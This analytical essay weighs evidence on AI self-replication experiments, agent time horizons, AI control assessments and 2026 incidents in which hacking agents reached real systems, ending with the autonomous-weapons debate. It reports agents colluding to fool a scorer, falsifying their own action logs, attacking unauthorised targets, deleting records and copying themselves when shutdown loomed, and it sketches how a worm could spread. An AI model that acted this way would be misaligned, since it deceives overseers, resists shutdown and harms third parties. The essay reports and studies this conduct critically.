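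That number would be hard to raise with these models. The server in the main experiment had eight expensive data-centre processors and room for two full-precision systems at a time. The population could hardly have grown beyond two unless a copy found another such server, got into it and ran there without the owner noticing. The study also includes a warning that AIs would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". No trial tested collusion, and the warning mainly makes the finding sound more frightening.

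### Breaking in first

In Palisade Research's May 2026 study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, models also had to break into computers with planted weaknesses, and each working copy could then attack the next computer. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

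| Model | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 6% to 19% |

Claude Opus's 81% success rate attracted the most attention, but it applies only to the first machine. Qwen, a much less capable model, makes the later attempts. If Opus installs the 27-billion-weight version and each copy gets one try, the chance of reaching a second machine is about 27%, and of reaching a third about 9%. The two Qwen models' lower rates are better evidence about replication because those models copied themselves, while Opus installed a different model.

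The rate of improvement is harder to dismiss. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 succeeded only about 5% of the time in May 2025. Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from the laboratory rates, assuming the models would spread just as well in the real world. Its results depend on that assumption, which critics dispute.

In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that autonomous AI self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". That is true in the laboratory, but Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test machines to soft jelly, said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even "a medium level of monitoring". He still thought the research had value.

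O'Reilly also objects that an AI replicator might have to move 100 gigabytes for every machine it took over. This objection is strong against large models and weaker against small ones. At a gigabit per second, which is common inside companies, 100 gigabytes takes 13 minutes to transfer. That delay wouldn't stop the replicator, though an alert defender could notice the traffic. A 4.5-gigabyte model would take 36 seconds. It would still be 12 million times the size of Slammer, which congested the internet's links with 376 bytes, so a large population of AI replicators could not spread at anything like Slammer's speed.

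### A worm that used its victims' computers

In June 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a more complete replicator in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as simulated household devices, sent their prompts to the nearest machine that could run the model. The worm therefore ran without any AI company's service or paid computing.

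Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chain reached seven generations, and the average was about five. If every generation had grown by the same factor, five generations adding up to 20 copies would imply an R of about 1.5, meaning that each copy made about 1.5 new ones on average. The worm also used three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, which a worm with fixed instructions could not have done.

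An R of 1.5 would mean an epidemic on any network like this one. The researchers had given every machine a weakness, though of a kind common in the real world, and nobody was trying to find or remove the worm. On a real network, the share of machines open to attack (s) would be lower, and the rate at which copies stop working (γ) would be higher. The worm also spread slowly. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, doubling about every 38 hours, while Mirai doubled every 75 minutes early in its spread.

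Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have hidden the worm and were not trying to make it as effective as possible, so a criminal version might do better. Their claim that a self-replicating AI adversary is already a "present capability" is fair if it means that a competent team can build one, but their work gives little evidence of how long one would last outside the experiment.

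A worm could also be built around a stronger open model, and such a model may be available soon. Axios reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expects to have an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. That model would probably be very large, so it could run only in data centres or on similar hardware.

### Anthropic's cheap devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked how little hardware an AI model needs to copy itself. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they reported on 12 October 2026, based on several separate experiments, that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

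In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight of nine types. Copies could also leave notes for their successors, which raised the success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The weights did not change, so this is closer to passing down knowledge than to biological evolution, but the notes would help a replicator that kept encountering the same kinds of device.

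Another experiment split Gemma4-26B across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. That is about 18 words a minute, slower than most people type.

To test spreading, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and deliberately left them open, which made the network easy to spread through. GLM-5.2 set up a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

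So GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and the models it left behind could not have kept spreading on their own. Switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread. The post's most alarming claim, that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, therefore describes a system that might exist later, not the one Anthropic tested.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped write the main study of Mirai, told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that "self-replicating" is "somewhat of a misnomer" here. One of his reasons is that Anthropic divided a model among several devices, whereas a worm puts a full copy of itself on each. This objection seems too strict. If 15 devices that jointly run a model set up another 15 that do the same, the group has replicated, even though no single device has. Bailey expects that a more likely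 AI botnet would put a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. This prediction is more useful than his objection because defenders could look for where the instructions come from.

Bailey also called the break-in step trivial, yet he expects to see self-replicating models eventually. He thinks they will mainly shift work from people to AI. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt it to each new kind, which AI could do instead.

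### Has the projection come true?

Zhou and Freeman wrote that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". They gave a date only for matching GLM-5.2, but news reports made Anthropic's projection sound bolder. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* says that models could become capable of replicating across the internet by the end of 2026.

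As of early December 2026, the projection is unconfirmed and has a few weeks left. The obvious test is whether a model with 30 billion weights or fewer, given the same eight devices, can finish without help from a larger model. No model of that size did so in October. Success would confirm the part of the projection that has a deadline, but it would not show that the model could spread among real household devices, which have passwords, owners and unreliable connections.

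The trend also only weakly supports the claim, because Anthropic extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of general ability. Two models with the same index score can differ at a particular task, and finishing a long sequence of steps without a serious mistake is especially hard for small models. A small model might therefore reach GLM-5.2's score in December and still fail the test.

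The opposite error is also possible, since small models had already copied themselves under other conditions. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B did so in a third of its attempts in May, and Guan and colleagues' worm copied itself for several generations using a model that fits on one processor. Both used much better hardware than a TV box. Guan and colleagues also gave their model elaborate supporting software, which supplied technical facts that small models tend not to know. They suspect that earlier tests underrated small models by not giving them this help. If so, when small models become able to replicate depends partly on the quality of the supporting software, which the index doesn't measure.

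Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have said the summer of 2027. He added that Anthropic probably knows things he doesn't. His estimate is close enough to Anthropic's to lend theirs some support, but he had read theirs before giving his own.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology preferred to treat the post as a hypothetical. She told Global News, in *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), that nobody yet knows how likely models are to spread on their own, only that the chance is "not zero". Her description fits everything in the post after "soon after", but it understates the dated part, which is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

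Ciaran Martin, who detected vendor exaggeration in the post, also called it an interesting technical paper. Both remarks have some basis. Zhou and Freeman describe their tests as simplified, and they say the claim that some future agents will escape human control is a prediction that goes beyond their experiments. But Anthropic's publicity on X described a swarm that might fight off attempts to remove it and break into data centres. The experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times notes in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public soon after the publicity, which gives it a reason to seem important. Canal thinks worry about recklessness at rival companies is a likelier motive.

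### How fast a slow replicator would grow

Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device at the speed of the TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. Tom's Hardware multiplied the shortest of these times by two million devices, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, and got about 6,300 years of work for one agent. The arithmetic is correct but misleading, because each new copy can make more copies. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, and a single copy would reach that number in 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that would take between seven and 15 weeks.

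This assumes that nothing ever removes a copy, which is the weakest point of the scenario. Suppose a group of 15 stops working when it loses any one box. If each box stayed infected for 30 days on average, the group would last only two days, but a new copy takes at least three. R would be below 1 and the replicator would die out. To keep R above 1, the average box would have to stay infected for more than 44 days at the faster speed, or 94 at the slower. These figures show how much depends on reliability, but they don't rule the scenario out, because a replicator that could replace lost boxes wouldn't need each one to stay infected for nearly as long.

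An attacker who took over all two million boxes would still gain little computing power. Anthropic estimates that together they would do the work of about 40 H100s, processors that large data centres hold by the thousand. The boxes could still do harm by flooding websites with traffic, as Mirai's cameras did, but that doesn't require an AI model. The stronger reason to worry about slow replicators, given by Zhou and Freeman, is that they would be an early sign of faster ones able to enter better-protected machines.

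A doubling time of days would also give defenders time to act, which they did not have with Slammer. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict their access until they fix the problem, as some did with Mirai. Bailey also recommends familiar measures, such as patches and good passwords, and says that even misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices, which is probably true of small models.

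### Being able to and wanting to

All the success rates in these experiments measure capability, not propensity, because the researchers told the models what to do. A model that succeeds in 81% of attempts but never tries on its own is not dangerous until a person tells it to try. Even a 5% success rate could be dangerous if a model kept trying.

How much this matters depends on who starts the outbreak. Somebody who wants to release an AI worm needs only a capable model, and the experts who spoke to Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) thought criminals were a bigger concern than models acting on their own. Training a model to refuse such orders is a weak barrier if its weights are public. Canal said that EquiStamp's work with the research group FAR.AI had found that nearly every published way of removing a model's safeguards works. Lack of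 skill is still a barrier. Axios quotes a security researcher who said in June that much of the AI-written malware then in circulation wasn't very good.

An accidental outbreak, in which a model spreads without being asked to, would also require a propensity to self-replicate. The 2025 Fudan study provides a little evidence of this. Pan and colleagues gave a system an unrelated task with a long-term goal and let it discover that people planned to shut it down. In some trials, it then copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions to do so. The researchers had designed the situation to invite this response, so these few successes don't show how often models would copy themselves in ordinary use. Better evidence about propensity has to come from agents working on tasks unrelated to replication.

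## AI agents acting without permission

In 2026 several AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations during hacking exercises that had nothing to do with replication. Their developers had set the exercises but had not authorised these targets. Some researchers saw the break-ins as early confirmation that growing autonomy leads to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That claim needs evidence that agents can act on a large scale without help, that they tend to do so against their developers' wishes, and that people then fail to stop them.

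### The evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examined one route to loss of control, in which an AI system ends up with goals its developers did not intend and then seeks power because power helps with almost any goal.

There was already strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to go in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. A healthcare system from 2019 predicted the cost of patients' treatment to estimate how sick they were. Less money was spent on Black patients, so the system rated them as healthier than equally sick White patients.

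The evidence for power-seeking was mostly theoretical. It included proofs that, in some simplified mathematical settings, keeping many options open is the best strategy for most goals. Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Language models had produced text expressing a wish for power, but they may only have been imitating their training data.

The lack of examples of AI seeking power was weak evidence of safety, because the models of 2023 could barely carry out a long plan. That explanation becomes less convincing as agents improve, and the claim can't be checked if its supporters always expect the next generation to be the first to seek power. Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several said that evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they worried.

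### How long a task an agent can complete

Agents can now carry out much longer plans. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

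P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the time horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

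| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of about 16 hours. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

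The faster rate is uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that agents fail. To find where success drops to 50%, it needs tasks well beyond that point. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure is exact, 12 hours means the horizon doubled every three months between the two models. Five hours would mean it doubled every eight months, which is slower than the old trend, and 66 hours would mean it doubled every six weeks.

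METR knows least about its longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. METR now warns that time-horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable. The test can still show that agents have passed a certain level, but not by how much.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software tasks. His point about reliability is strong, since the Mythos model's horizon at 80% reliability was only about three hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the curve implies that it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, though METR has too few tasks to test this. Low reliability should matter a great deal to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. It is less reassuring about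 harmful actions, because an agent can keep trying.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is far below 16 hours, but the horizon still doubled about every five months.

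Naam emphasises in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had projected. The same rough fit also shows slow growth, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Agents seem to have got better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

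### A trend that changed pace

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly. In November 2026 METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

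Someone who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would therefore have badly underestimated the following year, and the forecast would have failed within months. Some of the change may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement could speed up the next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the faster pace mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by contrast, reports METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up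 came from using its own AI for research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four metrics, possibly because that test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

All of this is evidence about capability, and it doesn't directly show what agents tend to do. But faster progress gives developers less time to find that out before a stronger model arrives.

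### What METR found inside the companies

METR studied both questions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR assessed whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

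METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to finish. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. Three years after Hadshar's review, the evidence of agents gaming their goals was much stronger, but there was still no clear case of power-seeking.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise silently and that all of them could redact non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships. These conditions seem more likely to have made the companies look better than worse. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment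 for late 2026, which would test that forecast.

### The break-ins

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant to isolate them from one another, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. The fullest outside account, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main period of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

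The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing answers was not their main aim, because they had already worked out how to generate them. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

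Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The attack faded mainly because many agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because it had produced little that would help fool the scorer. The way the attack ended is therefore weak evidence about whether people could have stopped a more persistent group. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity.

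Anthropic has described four incidents involving its own models, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

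Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its own run piece by piece, without the surrounding context, it classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model acknowledge the possibility more often, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the target was live.

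In another experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and thinks it may have contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. The model's behavior looks more like reckless persistence than a plan to gain power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents, and no coordination between agents.

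### What three in 141,000 measures

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 hacking-exercise runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. One incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the three incidents involved six runs in total, or about one in 23,500.

The count was also incomplete because the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in those runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. That is about one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts came from work that gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

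A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude was told to hack something, had a working internet connection and had no easy solution within its limits. Anthropic has not published that number. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The model's behaviour can therefore look extremely rare or very common, depending on which runs are counted.

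The rate of three in 141,000 therefore fairly describes how often Anthropic's first search found a break-in. It does not measure how often models would break in if they had the chance, or how often they would do so in ordinary use, where few people ask for a cyberattack and released models have safeguards that were switched off in these exercises. The usual margin of error for a count of three would not help much, because all the incidents arose from one partner's exercises and were not independent.

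Simulations let researchers repeat the situation many times, but Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in real systems, or they might justify harmful actions there with the same claim, as Mythos 5 did. METR's *Notes* describe a related problem from November 2026. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake.

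Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough independent investigation would require rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. It might also involve removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

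### Normal technology or early confirmation

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and people to stay in control by familiar means, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. They distinguish capability from power, since even a very capable system can do little unless people give it access. They also expect commercial pressure to discourage uncontrollable systems, which would be too unreliable to be worth using.

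Much about the incidents fits this view. The isolation around OpenAI's tests failed, and Anthropic's exercises were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. The agents were trying to pass tests, and the testers had asked them to hack.

But the essay's optimism depends on companies maintaining ordinary controls, and two leading companies did not. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Commercial pressure may also do less to prevent accidents in internal tests, where no customer sees the agent misbehave. The distinction between capability and power also seems weaker, because these agents obtained access nobody had given them.

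Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, offers the most alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. She wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. The percentage conveys her alarm but can't be checked, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is. Her reasons are more useful, because she compares the incident with earlier cheating on scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, which researchers could track from one incident to the next.

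Cotra also thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. METR or another evaluator could test this ability under controlled conditions. Without such a test, the forecast would be hard to refute, because a well-hidden deployment would look the same from outside as no deployment. The rest of her scenario, in which the agents recruit stronger models and gradually take over the company, is an argument about how this could happen.

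Hadshar could not find an example of power-seeking, but the attack on Hugging Face may be one, depending on the definition. Her definition covers active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers did not intend. The agents gained access and recruited one another because this helped with their goal, as the theory predicts. They made much less effort to keep what they had gained. The incident is strong evidence that agents will seize resources to pass a test, and weaker evidence that they will seek lasting control.

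The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February, before the attack. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided it. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at levels that would enable it. They were unsure whether existing misbehaviour foreshadows anything worse, and reported that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, with some calling it implausible and others taking human extinction seriously.

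Their description of what agents can do was soon outdated. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour but lost track of longer ones. By May, METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that agents are estimated to complete 80% of the time, had passed three hours. Their uncertainty about how misbehaviour will develop has held up better. They cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive, which would make the problem grow. In Anthropic's simulations, however, its newer models took harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test successive models in the same situations, and the models would have to be unable to tell those situations from real use.

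## Autonomous weapons and the use of fear

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made to frighten people. The institute made its argument mostly through fiction, whereas Joy used novels and *Star Trek* to liven up an argument he also made in plain prose. Diplomats watched the film at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that month, and it drew more than two million views within weeks.

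### The film and its claims

The head of a fictional company shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises a face, evades capture and fires a small explosive charge into a dummy's skull. He says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city and that nobody can stop them. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians from one party and student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had the idea for the film, tells viewers that it shows technologies that already exist being combined.

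The story contains five factual claims: that small drones can be cheap, that they can recognise their targets, that companies can mass-produce them, that no defence works against them, and that unknown attackers can use them to kill on a large scale. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark had already made the last claim in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, which warned of low-cost micro-robots that could kill thousands anonymously.

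The film is not evidence for any of this. Russell told Crowder (2017), of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the drones were entirely computer-generated, so viewers did not see a demonstration. The filmmakers could also have a fictional salesman make claims without committing to them, and viewers can't tell which ones they would defend. When Crowder asked whether the drones really were unstoppable, Russell answered that a salesman would of course say that, then added that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

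Russell was more specific in the interview than in the film. He thought it would take his group a few months to build a single drone that could fly into a building and find a particular person by face. He thought a wartime crash programme would take less than two years to produce a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, who had helped write the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, responded to the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He called it excellent propaganda but a failure as an argument, in an opening that appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of the film's four other assumptions, which he rated from questionable to "completely fanciful": governments would mass-produce tiny drones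 as weapons of mass destruction, defences would fail, governments would lose control of military-grade weapons, and terrorists would manage large coordinated attacks.

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, an American drone already coming off production lines that dives at people and explodes. They also cited a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm, and they doubted that anyone needed so many just for reconnaissance. But each machine had only some of the features of the film's drone. The Switchblade had a wingspan of 0.6 metres and needed a radio link, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons.

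Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and his coauthors compared this confidence with Britain's experience in the Blitz, when countermeasures after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties were no more than 1.5% effective. The comparison is better than it first looks, because a bomber has to survive many trips, and at a 1.5% risk per trip it has only about an even chance of surviving 50. A drone of this kind flies once, so the defender has to stop most of the swarm on its first attack. On the other hand, British gunners were firing at night at aircraft several kilometres up, whereas the film's drones have to come within reach of a net.

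Scharre and Russell both expected small attacks by terrorists, but they disagreed about whether terrorists could get drones in huge numbers. Scharre conceded that nobody can stop terrorists from getting crude home-made versions of these weapons. Russell told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, and that autonomy matters only for attacks with tens of thousands. Russell and his coauthors noted that ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough for millions of drones if the black market had them. At $500 each, the whole budget would have bought four million, but ISIS would have had no money left for anything else, and no such market existed.

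They also called mass destruction "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", because a few people could launch unlimited numbers of weapons. This goes too far. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but drones do not replicate themselves, so somebody still has to build or buy each one, charge it, and carry it to within a few kilometres of its victim.

### What the Libya report established

The first widely reported incident that may have involved autonomous weapons took place in Libya in 2020. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, wrote that remotely flown aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous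 weapons could attack without a data link to their operator.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". The panel had established less. The word "or" in its report leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can work without a data link may still have had one. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. In an article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, James Vincent of The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to describe Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, it seems to describe the air-defence systems those troops were using.

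Watching the attack would not have shown whether the drones were acting autonomously, because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not a person is flying it, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent. Kallenborn thought the panel had strongly implied that the drones used machine learning to choose targets, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that nobody knew. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that it is impossible to say. The manufacturer had advertised software that could engage vehicles and people, but after the panel's report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements are weak evidence, because the advertisement was meant to impress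 buyers and the denial to avoid blame.

Even if confirmed, an autonomous strike in Libya would not have been the first under a broad definition. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. The Libyan strike would have been new in using software to pick people out of video, which is much more likely to make mistakes than a radar detector.

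### Drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

The war in Ukraine has provided far better evidence about cost and production. Small attack drones there typically cost about $500, and Ukraine alone makes millions of them a year. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver estimated in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017) that a palm-sized version would cost $200, which now looks optimistic but not absurd. The claims that such drones would be cheap and mass-produced have therefore come true, except that the real drones are much bigger than a palm. Scharre was wrong to doubt that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones, but he has so far been right that they would not use them to wipe out cities.

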